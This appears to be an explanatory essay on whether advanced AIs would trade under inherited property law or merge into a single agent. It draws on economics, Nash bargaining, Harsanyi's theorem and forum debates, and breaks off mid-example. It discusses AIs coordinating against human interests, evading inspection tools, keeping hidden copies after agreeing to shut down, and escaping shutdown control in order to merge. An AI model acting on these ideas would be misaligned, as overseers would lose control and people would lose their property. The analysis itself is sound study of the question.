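# Will advanced AIs trade under law or merge into one agent?

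## The two forecasts and the terms they use

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems now work as agents that choose actions in pursuit of goals, often with little human supervision. If such agents come to do most of the world's work, they will have to deal with one another, and writers on AI disagree about how. Some expect many AIs with different goals to go on trading under property and contract law descended from today's, while humans live on what they own. Others expect AIs to combine their goals and act as one agent, because separate agents spend resources on bargaining, checking each other and enforcing agreements.

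The economist Robin Hanson, the writer Guive Assadi and the scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein defend versions of the trading forecast. The merger forecast goes back at least to Wei Dai's mailing-list post *trade or merge?* (2008), and the AI researcher Beren Millidge has since taken it up. Both forecasts concern AIs more capable and independent than today's, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from economics, the mathematics of combining goals, game theory, history, biology, experiments on AI systems, and AI agents already in use.

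### Trade under inherited law

Assadi's essay *The case for AI property rights* (last revised January 2026) gives a plain version of the trading forecast. He would let AIs earn wages, turn down work, make contracts and own property as people do. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the host Daniel Filan sketched the world that might follow by about 2100, and Assadi agreed with it. In this scenario, AIs work alongside humans for some decades because each can do things the other cannot. Later, AIs do essentially all the work, and humans become rentiers, people who live on income from property. They own land and companies, including companies that supply data and computing power, but not the AIs themselves, and they spend their income on what the AIs make.

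Assadi argues that AIs much stronger than humans would leave humans' property alone because each AI would fear being next. Similarly, 49 American states could amend the constitution and take Alaska's property, worth roughly $1 trillion, and the Alaskans could not stop them. He argues that the other states hold back mainly because nobody's property would look safe afterwards.

Others hold this view for different reasons. Hanson's 2009 version relies on a law that AIs and humans both accept. Salib and Goldstein assume that AIs will still want to hire humans, for instance to maintain data centers, so that both sides gain from trade. As Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, they set aside the most capable AIs, because such AIs may need nothing from humans. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that developers will deploy many distinct systems, on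 different architectures and in different jurisdictions, and that each will benefit from legal protection against the others as well as against humans. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, also expects AI agents to use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete. But this part of the forecast covers only AIs, and a court that settles disputes between them would not have to hear a case brought by a human.

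Assadi names three arrangements that would defeat his own: property rights only for one superintelligent AI, only for AIs with superhuman skill at coordination, or only for AIs as such. He thought a single AI was unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else, and put a 5 to 10% chance on AI software improving itself in a runaway loop.

### One goal instead of many

Dai suggested that merging would spare AIs the recurring costs of trade. His later post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) used this idea to argue against Hanson. If AIs can keep the peace among themselves by combining their goals, they don't need laws for that purpose, and humans cannot count on being protected by laws that AIs don't need.

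Millidge, in his keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop (2025), reaches a similar conclusion by considering what has limited the size of empires. A pharaoh who sends out a general has to worry that the general will try to replace him, and Millidge argues that problems of this kind have kept any one empire from taking over the rest. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. If coordination becomes that easy, minds may gain more by joining a larger mind than by staying outside it, and the process could end in a singleton, one agent in control of everything. Millidge thinks that state would be permanent, but he is far from sure the world would reach it. Minds might come together for some purpose and then separate, as the cells of slime molds do, and a mind several light-minutes across could complete a thought only every few minutes.

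Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill humanity, are less sure that AIs will merge. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, describes three ways to end up with one AI: a single system makes a breakthrough and dominates its rivals, several AIs build one successor to represent their combined goals, or AIs fuse their minds to avoid wasteful competition. Soares and Yudkowsky think the outcome is hard to predict, but their forecast for humans does not depend on it.

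### Four outcomes

How many agents there will be is a separate question from whether the rules they follow, or the goal they share, give humans anything. People arguing about AI often conflate the two. The answers combine in four ways.

| | Humans get something | Humans get nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs stay separate** | Thousands of AIs rent land from human owners, and a court evicts any AI that stops paying. | Two AIs divide a continent, respect the border between them to the inch, and clear the humans off both halves. |
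| **AIs merge** | An AI that wants paperclips merges with one that wants humans to flourish, and the merged agent reserves a tenth of its resources for humans. | An AI that wants paperclips merges with one that wants staplers, and the merged agent turns everything, farmland included, into office supplies. |

Soares and Yudkowsky see nothing odd in a law among AIs that ignores humans. Nobody concludes that a farmer who takes eggs from a hen also steals from people, and *If Anyone Builds It* applies the same reasoning to an AI that takes human property but honors its deals with other AIs. A companion page, *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, adds that it makes little difference to humans whether one AI or a group takes power at their expense. The page allows one exception, a group in which an AI already cares about humans, which corresponds to the merger in the table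 that sets aside a tenth.

Millidge is more hopeful about mergers for a related reason. An AI with no interest in paperclips will not join a mind that wants only paperclips, so a mind that grows by recruiting members has to offer a goal they can accept. A singleton that wins by conquest has no such constraint, and Millidge writes in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that any property rights under it survive at its whim. But on his argument, only those whose consent the growing mind needs have a say in its goal, and humans may not be among them.

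Formal work on coalitions has the same gap. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models negotiators who can make binding agreements among ever larger groups, up to a grand coalition of all of them. If the negotiators are software agents acting for clients, their coalition may be efficient for its members but a cartel to everyone else. The model does not distinguish between the two.

### What counts as one AI, and what counts as merging

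Soares and Yudkowsky define "a single AI" in a footnote as a body of powerful thinking machinery, of any size, whose parts do not seriously compete with one another as it expands. Under this definition, a million copies that work toward the same end are parts of one AI. Soares and Yudkowsky consider the question of how to count AIs more semantic than substantive, because AIs lack the clear boundaries of evolved organisms.

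How many AIs there are is a substantive question for a court. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models, and one of the AIs involved ends up using a defense contractor's network. There could be eighteen assistants or one. A penalty deters only if it falls on whatever would have acted differently to avoid it, so Arbel, Goldstein and Salib look for lasting units with stable, coherent goals.

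Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test of behavior instead: a group is one collective agent if its behavior can be predicted by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. Their example is the actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The critic learns only to predict rewards accurately, and the actor learns only to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but the pair behaves as if it did. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that even a market, whose buyers and sellers want different things, can be described this way. If so, a society of AIs trading under law might also count as one agent, and the test could not show which forecast had come true. The footnote's test suits the dispute better because it depends on whether the parts seriously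 compete, although the result depends heavily on what "seriously" means, since even departments of one company compete for budget.

Writers use "merging" or "unity" for at least five things. One is building a successor agent, where two AIs design a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, check it during construction, and transfer their information and assets to it. Another is mutual self-modification, where each AI rewrites its own goal into the same combined goal and keeps running. Dai thought this would work as well as a successor if someone, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the change. In both cases a single new goal replaces the old ones, which is merger in the strict sense.

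In weight merging, engineers combine the weights of two neural networks (the numerical parameters set by training), for example by averaging them, to get a single network. Millidge mentions this together with shared goals, but merging weights does not guarantee shared goals. It involves no bargaining over goals, and the new network may not pursue a fair mixture of what the old ones pursued. He also compares AIs that pass weights to each other with bacteria, which pass genes to each other but remain separate cells.

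Many copies of one model start with the same weights and perhaps the same goal, so they don't have to negotiate to act as one. But copies with different tasks and memories may drift into conflict. Arbel and colleagues expect some clusters of AIs to share goals, others to compete, and others to do some of each.

Finally, agents in a close alliance keep their own goals and their own property. *Does the grand coalition form?* notes that software agents can easily make an alliance hold, for example with collateral in escrow or bonds that a member forfeits on leaving. People sometimes call this merging too. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, one ending of the scenario *AI 2027* has an American AI merge with its Chinese rival, after which they split the world between them. Two agents that split the world still have two goals, so this sounds more like a treaty. A reader's comment on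 *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* describes an in-between case, in which a ruling AI named Consensus-1 enforces a treaty but ownership stays divided. The treaty limits one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%, and leaves the rest to human mechanisms such as companies that buy mining rights to asteroids.

### Utility, efficiency and the disagreement point

Both camps take their vocabulary from economics and game theory. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use a formal definition of an agent as anything that, in every situation, picks the course of action with the highest expected utility, given what everyone else is doing. This definition concerns only behavior, not inner experience. On its own it is too broad, because even a stone meets it. Everything a stone does is optimal for a utility function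 that gives all outcomes the same number. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore distinguish non-trivial agents, whose behavior changes with the situation.

Suppose two AIs, A and B, want the same 100 tons of steel. A's utility is the number of tons that become paperclips, and B's is the number that become staplers. Fighting would destroy 40 tons and give each an even chance of taking the remaining 60. Expected utility is the average utility over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so each AI's expected utility from fighting is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30. The pair (30, 30) is the disagreement point, the expected utility each side gets if bargaining fails.

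An agreement that gives each AI 40 tons and leaves 20 to rust is better for both than fighting, but it is not Pareto-efficient, since one AI could get more steel without the other getting less. Splits of 50 and 50, 65 and 35, and 100 and 0 are all Pareto-efficient, though B would refuse the last because it can expect 30 tons from a fight. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't determine the split. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties will settle where the product of their gains over the disagreement point is largest. Here that product is (a − 30) × (b − 30), with a and b adding up to 100, and it peaks at 50 each. These numbers would be the same if the steel had belonged to humans beforehand, because a deal's efficiency is judged only for the parties counted, which here are the two AIs.

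Suppose humans take B's place, with utility equal to the tons they have for their own use, and that they had 60 tons before any AI existed. If talks with A break down, A takes 50 tons, the conflict destroys 40, and humans keep 10. Nash's rule then gives humans 30 tons and A 70. Both sides do better than they would in a conflict, and no steel is destroyed, but humans have half of what they started with. Mohseni builds a general model on this difference between what humans had before AI and what they would have if bargaining failed. In that model, humans keep their old standard of living only if the AI cares enough about them or if they have enough leverage, meaning things they can withhold from the AI or losses they can impose on it. In the steel example, if humans could cut what A takes in a conflict from 50 tons to 10, while still keeping 10 themselves, Nash's rule would give them 50 tons,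 which is 10 fewer than they had before AI.

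## Economic theory: why AIs might merge instead of trading

In the steel example, two AIs agreed on an even split without using any time or resources to negotiate. Real bargains take time, each side hides what it knows, and someone has to enforce the deal. The economic case for merging is that AIs could avoid these problems in a way that people cannot.

### From the theory of the firm to "trade or merge?"

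The economist Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why companies exist if markets are so good at arranging production. He answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate and write contracts, whereas an employer can tell an employee what to do. Giving instructions has costs too, which rise as the firm grows. A firm therefore expands until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing outside. *Coordination in the History of Economics* describes a similar split in how economists used the word "coordination". In the 1880s they used it for the arrangement of work inside a firm, and in the early 20th century they extended it to the whole economy. Dai's argument implies that, among AIs, one firm could grow to include the whole economy.

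Dai started his 2008 post with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs for as long as the company exists. Agency costs are the losses from managers and employees pursuing their own interests, plus the expense of monitoring them.

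Two AIs have the same choice, but Dai thought merging would suit them much better. If they merged by building a successor agent, it would have no staff with other ambitions, so the permanent agency costs would disappear. The original AIs would need to check the successor's goal only once, while building it, which Dai thought would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton. Deciding how to weight the original goals is a separate difficulty. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) noted that two AIs that are rational by the usual standard may be willing to merge only into an AI that is not.

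The nearest human equivalent of such a merger may be a marriage between two noble houses, whose heir inherits both estates. But the parents cannot choose what the heir will want, and they usually keep the estates until they die.

Minds that cannot merge this way could still rewrite their own goals to match, but they may need a trusted third party to check the change. Dai noted that this process might therefore stop when two groups are left, because there would be no third party. It could also stop at three groups, because the one checking the change would be helping its two rivals combine against it. AIs that can build a successor together don't need a third party, since each can watch the construction.

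Dai also knew that he was treating intelligence as the pursuit of a fixed goal, a view he had argued against elsewhere. An AI might, for example, want answers to certain philosophical questions. He replied that once it had the answers, its remaining work would look like pursuing a goal. But an AI still looking for the answers may have reason to put off merging, in case they change what it wants.

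### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, two AIs together produce 1 unit of output a year. Trading costs them 2% of that, or 0.02 a year. A merger would cost 0.30 once, for designing and checking the successor, and would save the 0.02 every year forever. The discount rate is 5%, so a sum due in a year is worth about 5% less than the same sum today. The savings are therefore worth 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.40 today, and the AIs would gain 0.10 by merging.

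Now suppose that the merged agent has internal costs of 1% a year, because its parts have to keep each other informed and check that none has drifted from the common goal. The yearly saving falls to 0.01, which is worth only 0.20 today, so the AIs do better by continuing to trade. Merging and trading are equally good when internal costs are 0.5%.

| Case | Saved in the first year | Worth today | Cost of merging | Better choice |
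|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged agent has no internal costs | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Merge |
| Merged agent has internal costs of 1% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Trade |
| No internal costs, but better contracts cut the cost of trade to 1% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Trade |
| Internal costs of 1%, and output grows 3% a year | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Merge |

Coase anticipated the third case when he noted that an invention such as the telephone lowers both the cost of running a firm and the cost of using the market, so firms may grow or shrink depending on which cost falls more. AI could likewise make contracts cheaper to write and enforce while making mergers easier. Dai's conclusion depends on merging staying cheaper than trade as both costs fall. In the last case, growth supports his conclusion, because a small yearly saving on a fast-growing output is worth a lot.

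### Companies without a size limit

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) reached a similar conclusion without assuming that AIs combine their goals. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. In many industries, bigger companies are more efficient because they spread fixed costs over more sales or because a network is more valuable when more people use it.

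Combining monopolies in different industries can also reduce waste. Suppose a mine can dig a ton of ore for $10 but, as a monopolist, charges $14. A smelter that could get $12 of value from the ton won't buy it, and the economy loses $2. The mine might offer that smelter a lower price if it knew how much the smelter valued the ore, but every smelter would understate the value to get the discount. A single owner of both the mine and the smelter could move the ore at cost.

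Dai thinks companies can't grow forever because coordination costs rise faster than the number of people involved. In a company staffed by copies of one AGI, all loyal to the chief executive, most of these costs would vanish. The copies would have no reason to hide information from each other, and nobody would need to audit them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made much the same point in his book *Superintelligence*, and added that an AI with loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for rivals to poach or bribe.

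Considering only economic output, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* predicts that some countries may nationalize their productive resources and put them under one AGI, perhaps loyal to a supreme leader, and so outcompete countries that refuse. In this scenario, one goal spreads by copying rather than by AIs merging their goals, and what humans get depends on whom the AGI serves.

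The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the economics compelling but questioned the politics. He argued that the law already stops companies from gaining too much power, and that a country doesn't vanish because its economy is less efficient, so nothing like natural selection would force countries to centralize. Dai answered that inefficient countries would lose bargaining power even if they survived, and that military competition and leaders' desire for prestige also push countries to centralize. He also pointed out that many intellectuals had once expected, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform markets, and he took this as a warning about his own method.

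Coase's account of why firms stop growing gives another reason for caution. He attributed much of the limit to mistakes. As a firm takes on more transactions, of more kinds and in more places, its managers get worse at putting resources to their best use, even if its workers are loyal. An AGI might also have better judgment than human managers, but that judgment would need to improve fast enough to keep up with the growth of what it managed.

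### Copied skills

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who also works on AI safety, argues that trade and specialization matter mainly where many individuals have different skills and resources and cannot easily pass on their skills. A surgeon needs years to train another surgeon, so hospitals hire surgeons. An AI that lacks a skill might copy the weights of an AI that has it.

Gietelink Oldenziel compares biology, the human economy and a future society of AIs. Organisms copy genes but not brains, communicate very little, and compete hard without central planning. People cannot copy their brains either, but they communicate more, compete less fiercely and have somewhat more central planning. AIs could copy minds directly and exchange information extremely fast, which might leave little specialization and perhaps only one sovereign individual. He puts question marks beside most of his predictions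 about AIs.

Copying removes only some of the reasons for trade. An AI that owns a lithium mine and another that owns a chip factory still have something to exchange, even if they run on identical weights. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who defends the trading forecast, makes a similar point about retired people, who keep trading with what they own. An AI with a rare skill may also sell copies of it. And copying a skill need not copy a goal, so two equally skilled AIs can still want the same 100 tons of steel for different purposes.

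### What one AI can verify about another

Dai's argument depends heavily on the single check during construction. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld propose extending game theory to advanced AI agents, which differ in some ways from the players it has traditionally studied. For example, other programs can sometimes read an AI's code.

The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Cousin it, in *AI cooperation in practice*, describes two programs, A and B, that can cooperate in this game. Each searches, for a limited number of steps, for a proof that A and B will do the same thing, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. This seems circular because each program's choice depends on the other's, but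 a theorem of logic called the diagonal lemma lets the programs construct a statement that refers to its own provability: "if both programs can prove this statement, they will do the same thing." Using this statement, both can prove that they will do the same thing, so both cooperate. The two programs can use different methods of proof, as long as they rely only on what both can prove.

George Hotz, a programmer, doubts that advanced AIs will resemble these programs. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he suggests that the crux is whether AIs will look more like formal systems or like inscrutable matrices of weights. He expects inscrutable matrices, more or less forever, so he thinks two superintelligent AIs would defect against each other in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky thinks they would find a way to cooperate.

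An AI might also show another AI fake code, and a more capable AI could make a better fake. Tim Freeman suggested a way to rule this out. Each AI rebuilds itself from scratch while the other watches, so the other can see which program ends up running. Dai adapted the idea for mergers: A and B build one new machine, hand it their resources and shut down. Neither has to fear handing over first, because they can program the machine to act exactly as A would have if B doesn't hand over its resources, exactly as B would have if A doesn't, and to carry out the joint plan only if both do.

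Dai conjectured that merging and reading each other's code make the same agreements possible. Two readers, Benja and cousin_it, worked out a proof for two-player games. Under either method, the players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the steel example, if each AI can count on 30 tons from a fight, they can sustain any split that gives both at least 30. The result weakens the case for merging, because AIs that can check each other well enough to merge can also make binding agreements while staying separate. It should not reassure humans who hope to share the AIs' courts, since the AIs could do without courts whether or not they merged.

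Another reader objected that neither method settles how to divide the gains. Dai replied that he was trying to solve enforcement without courts and had left bargaining as a separate problem. He thinks enforcement is usually the harder problem. Suppose country A would win a war against country B with probability 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each side. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die that gives A the same odds. But if A loses the roll and nothing binds it, it can go to war anyway, so agreeing to the die would raise B's chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.99.

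Watching the construction of a successor works less well if the successor is a neural network. A network's goals come from training rather than from code that engineers write line by line, so AIs that watched every step of the training might still not know what the successor wanted. Human developers already have this problem with their own models. It is also hard to verify that the original AIs have shut down. One could leave a copy of itself and some of its money on a rented server, and inspecting the successor wouldn't reveal it. A critic of Dai's 2019 argument pointed out that humans have bodies, which makes it harder for them to hide after breaking a deal. If the parties have to keep looking for hidden copies, verification is no longer a one-time task.

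The same critic doubted that an AI would have a separate utility function that it could combine with another's, since its goals might be encoded in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. Dai replied that the AIs could merge without writing the function down, by isolating the part of each network that encodes it and training a new network to pursue a weighted average of the two outputs. If some AIs' goals are too entangled with the rest of the network, he expected AIs with separable goals to outcompete them, because those could merge. This assumes that making an AI's goals separable doesn't greatly reduce its ability. If Dai is right, the winners may not be the AIs that humans would choose. One answer to the forum question *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* suggests that AIs with simple values, such as maximizing paperclips, have an advantage at coordinating, and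 calls this bad news.

AIs now have owners, who may not want outsiders to see inside their AIs. Some critics of the idea that AIs will collude expect companies to inspect their own AIs closely, largely with the help of other AIs. These critics see no reason why AIs with different owners should be transparent to each other. They add that most ways AIs could come to trust each other would also help humans oversee them. For example, if two AIs can make plans by email, an overseer can pose as an AI and ask about the plans. The usual reply is that this argument assumes that oversight is effective, and that an AI much smarter than the tools used to inspect it might evade them.

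Owners could also face pressure to loosen control of their AIs. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that an AI that lets a human shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with an AI that doesn't, or with one that answers to a different human. Mergers are therefore less likely while owners insist on keeping this control. But if merging brings a large advantage, owners who keep control fall behind those who give it up.

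### Shared goals and scattered knowledge

*Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk* quotes Hanson calling it implausible that all AGIs would naturally coordinate to merge into a single system. He has also said that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai thinks that differences in values cause most real-world coordination costs, so he asked Hanson what the other factors were. Dai got no answer and said he remained somewhat uncertain as a result.

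Two lifeguards who both want to save everyone may swim to the same person and leave another to drown. Shah gave an example from his time in large companies. He didn't object to a company's aims, but its plan was so large and complex that he couldn't easily understand it, and explaining all of it to everyone might not have been worth it.

Dai's more general reply to Hanson was that AI designers, or evolution among AIs, will eventually explore far more kinds of mind than biological evolution did. Some of these minds will coordinate much better than humans, and competition will favor them. Another participant objected that natural selection also favors organisms that benefit from cooperation without contributing. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with a mechanism to ensure that both sides do their part, so the argument again depends on verification.

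The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case against central control in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy needs is local and short-lived, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship has room for more cargo. No central planner can collect it all in time. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users economize without having to learn why. Hayek's argument doesn't depend on people having different goals, so it would still apply if they all shared one.

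Dai's reply borrows from Hanson, who described firms whose divisions run like separate companies while a chief executive looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them. A single AGI could organize the whole economy this way, with copies of itself running the divisions and charging each other efficient prices. Shah worried that such divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so the AGI would learn less from which firms succeed and which fail. Dai said that each division could keep its own accounts and the AGI could close any that lost more than it was worth to the rest. Shah became more convinced that conflicts of interest are a bigger problem than lack of information.

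Internal prices resolve part of Hayek's objection. But in a market, a manufacturer who expects the price of tin to fall may trade with one who expects it to rise, and the price reflects both judgments. Copies of one AI are likely to make the same mistake at the same time, and every division's accounts would then be wrong.

Even if internal prices worked well, they would not protect human owners' property. The divisions would invoice each other, but the same agent would own everything they held. It could move a factory from one division to another without compensation, as a company can today, and no owner would see this as a threat to property. Assadi argues that AIs would respect human property because each would fear that its own would be taken next, but this argument requires the AIs to be separate owners.

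### Handover before merger

Barnett accepts that AIs may one day coordinate far better than humans, but he thinks humans don't need to solve that problem now. He argues that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees and will improve step by step, so power should concentrate gradually and visibly, and people could pull back if the harms looked too great. He expects humans to hand control of the world to AIs when the AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans and far from perfectly. A perfectly coordinated coalition would become a threat later, and humanity's smarter descendants could deal with it.

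A gradual change in ability can bring a sudden change in behavior. In the worked example, if internal costs start at 1% and fall by a tenth of a percentage point each year, the two AIs keep trading for five years and then do better by merging. An observer counting mergers would see no trend before then. Barnett could answer that costs differ between pairs of AIs, so the first mergers would be a warning. But the warning would help only if people acted on it, and one of his critics pointed out that governments have had decades of warning about climate change.

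Barnett also said that current AIs cannot merge. Dai replied that engineers routinely merge models by manipulating their weights, and that developers could also train a new model with the combined data and computing power of two old ones. Barnett said he had meant merging two agents into one that pursues both sets of values, and he doubted that combining weights reliably does this. Dai asked why the limits of current AIs should count as evidence about future ones.

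Dai's main answer is that the problem of a later merger may have no solution once AIs are in control, in which case the only remedy would have been to keep humans in charge, for instance by pausing AI development. Barnett thinks that when a problem is neither imminent nor clearly inevitable, it is usually better to leave it to smarter agents with more information. But the years after the handover are the ones that matter for humans living off their property, and the smarter agents would include the AIs that stood to gain from merging.

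Dai would rather hold off on AI and make biological humans more intelligent first. He does not assume that a singleton would be the worse outcome, because he thinks there is a roughly equal chance that a decentralized future turns out badly and some kind of singleton would have been one of the best ways to prevent that.

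## Mathematics: what goal a merged agent would have

Two AIs that decide to build a successor have to agree on its goal. Dai proposed a weighted average of their utility functions, and a theorem in welfare economics seems to support him. But he also found two cases in which rational AIs would refuse such a merger. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell later modeled AIs that disagree about facts. In their model, a party's weight rises or falls with the accuracy of its predictions.

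### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered how a society should rank its options when its members want different things. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states his theorem with three premises. Each member ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility. The society does so too. And if every member finds one prospect at least as good as another, the society agrees, and it ranks that prospect strictly higher if at least one member does. From these premises it follows that the society ranks prospects by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. With two members, the sum is

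U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

In a merger, the original AIs are the members and the successor is the society. If the AIs want a successor that maximizes expected utility and never passes up a change that helps one of them without harming the other, they have to give it a weighted sum of their goals.

The reason is visible on a graph that plots each plan open to the successor as a point, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The successor can also choose between plans at random, which fills in any dents in the outer edge of the set. The Pareto-efficient plans lie on this edge, called the Pareto frontier. Through any point on the frontier, one can draw a straight line that has the whole set on one side. The line's slope gives a pair of weights for A's and B's utilities under which no plan has a higher weighted sum than the plan at that point. *Modeling evidential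 cooperation in large worlds* (2023) notes both this and the converse, that a choice of weights picks out a point on the frontier.

### Setting the weights

Peitler and Schlag (2024) point out in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. The AIs cannot simply add up their utility functions, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If an AI multiplies all its utilities by ten, it makes the same choices as before but has ten times the influence on the sum. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* gives this as a reason why players could easily manipulate a plain sum.

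Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute once looked for a single way to settle negotiations or merge competing moral theories. According to *Gains from trade*, a post about one proposal, a weighted sum seemed clearly right to them, but they found problems with every way of setting the weights.

If the AIs set the weights by bargaining, one answer is Nash's rule, which is to maximize the product of the two parties' gains. Nash (1950) showed in *The Bargaining Problem* that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The parties don't settle for a deal if another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. Removing options they would not have chosen doesn't change the deal, and neither does rescaling a utility function.

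Nash's proof also shows how to get weights from this rule. He rescaled the utilities so that each side gains 1 at the solution, and showed that no available outcome then has a higher total. The bargained outcome therefore maximizes a weighted sum of the original utilities, in which each side's weight is inversely proportional to its gain before rescaling. Matveenko (2011), in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights*, credits Lloyd Shapley with using such weights in 1969 to connect Nash's solution to utilitarian solutions, which maximize the total, and egalitarian ones, which give both sides the same gain.

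This example again uses 100 tons of steel, but each AI's utility is now the square root of the tons it gets, so each extra ton matters less to it than the one before. If talks fail, B gets nothing and A gets the amount in the left-hand column.

| A's tons if talks fail | A's tons under the deal | B's tons under the deal | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
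| 12.25 | 64 | 36 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 64 | 87 | 13 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

In the middle row, a deal raises A's utility from 3.5 to 8, a gain of 4.5, and B's from 0 to 6. Weights in the ratio 1/4.5 to 1/6 come to 0.57 and 0.43. A successor with those weights would choose the same split of 64 and 36 by itself. A gets the higher weight only because it has less to lose if talks fail.

The weights fit only the situation in which the AIs bargained. Peitler and Schlag note that no single ranking that follows expected utility theory always picks Nash's solution. If the successor later finds steel that suits staplers better than paperclips, it will still use the old weights, even if a new negotiation would have produced different ones.

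Weights work badly when utility equals tons, as in the earlier steel example. Every division of the steel gives a total utility of 100, so a successor with equal weights is indifferent between splitting the steel evenly and giving it all to one side. With a weight of 0.51 on paperclips and 0.49 on the other side's goal, it makes only paperclips. A comment on *Gains from trade* notes that, in general, maximizing a sum along a straight frontier almost always leads to one end of it.

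A frontier that is nearly straight has the same problem. In an example from *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026), party A can have everything it wants while party B still gets a little, or B can have everything it wants while A gets nothing. If B's small share is worth 1% of the most B could get, the plain sum is 1.01 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a successor that maximizes the sum leaves B with 1%. Nash's rule gives each party about half of what it wants.

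### Paperclips and staples

Dai based the first of his two cases, from September 2008, on a problem like this. One AI wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips, and the other wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each. So both may gain from a deal.

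Suppose a successor would have a 0.90 chance of success if it tried for paperclips and a 0.85 chance if it tried for staples. With equal weights, trying for paperclips is worth 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 to it and trying for staples is worth 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, so it always tries for paperclips. The staple AI can work this out in advance, so it refuses to merge if it has any chance of success on its own.

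The AIs could adjust the weights to about 0.486 for paperclips and 0.514 for staples, which makes each plan worth 0.437. The successor is then indifferent between the plans. It may flip a coin, but its goal also allows it to make paperclips every time. The balance is also fragile, because if the chance of success with staples rises from 0.85 to 0.86, staples are worth 0.442 and the successor always makes staples.

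No other weights would help, because under expected utility theory the value of a coin flip between two plans is the average of their values. The flip can therefore never be better than both plans, yet the two AIs need a successor that prefers the flip. The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar objection to Harsanyi in 1967. If a society is indifferent between giving a prize to Ann and giving it to Ben, Harsanyi's premises make it indifferent to tossing a coin for the prize, although many people would consider the coin toss fairer.

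One proposed repair is to draw the weights by lottery. The AIs build a machine that flips a coin as soon as it starts up. If the coin lands heads, the machine's goal puts all the weight on paperclips, and if it lands tails, all the weight on staples. The machine then maximizes expected utility in the ordinary way. Before the flip, the paperclip AI has a 0.45 chance of success and the staple AI a 0.425 chance, and both may prefer that to a war. Nash had allowed for deals that use chance to decide who gains.

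The lottery has to be binding, like the die roll that might replace a war. If both AIs hand over their resources and shut down before the coin lands, neither can back out, although a hidden copy of the loser still could. The result is an odd kind of merger, since the merged agent has only one of the two original goals. The losing AI ends up much as if it had lost a war, but without the damage a war would cause.

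AIs whose goals have diminishing returns don't need a lottery. In the table above, a successor with fixed weights divides the steel 64 to 36 and strictly prefers that split to any other. So how often the problem arises depends on what AIs want. A standard example in this literature, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible with no diminishing returns, is the kind for which a weighted sum works worst.

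### A lock and two guesses

In Dai's other example, the AIs want the same thing but disagree about a fact. They find an alien safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs $1, which would be worth 2 units of utility if spent elsewhere, and each AI values the contents of the safe at 3 units. Each is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind because they started from different assumptions.

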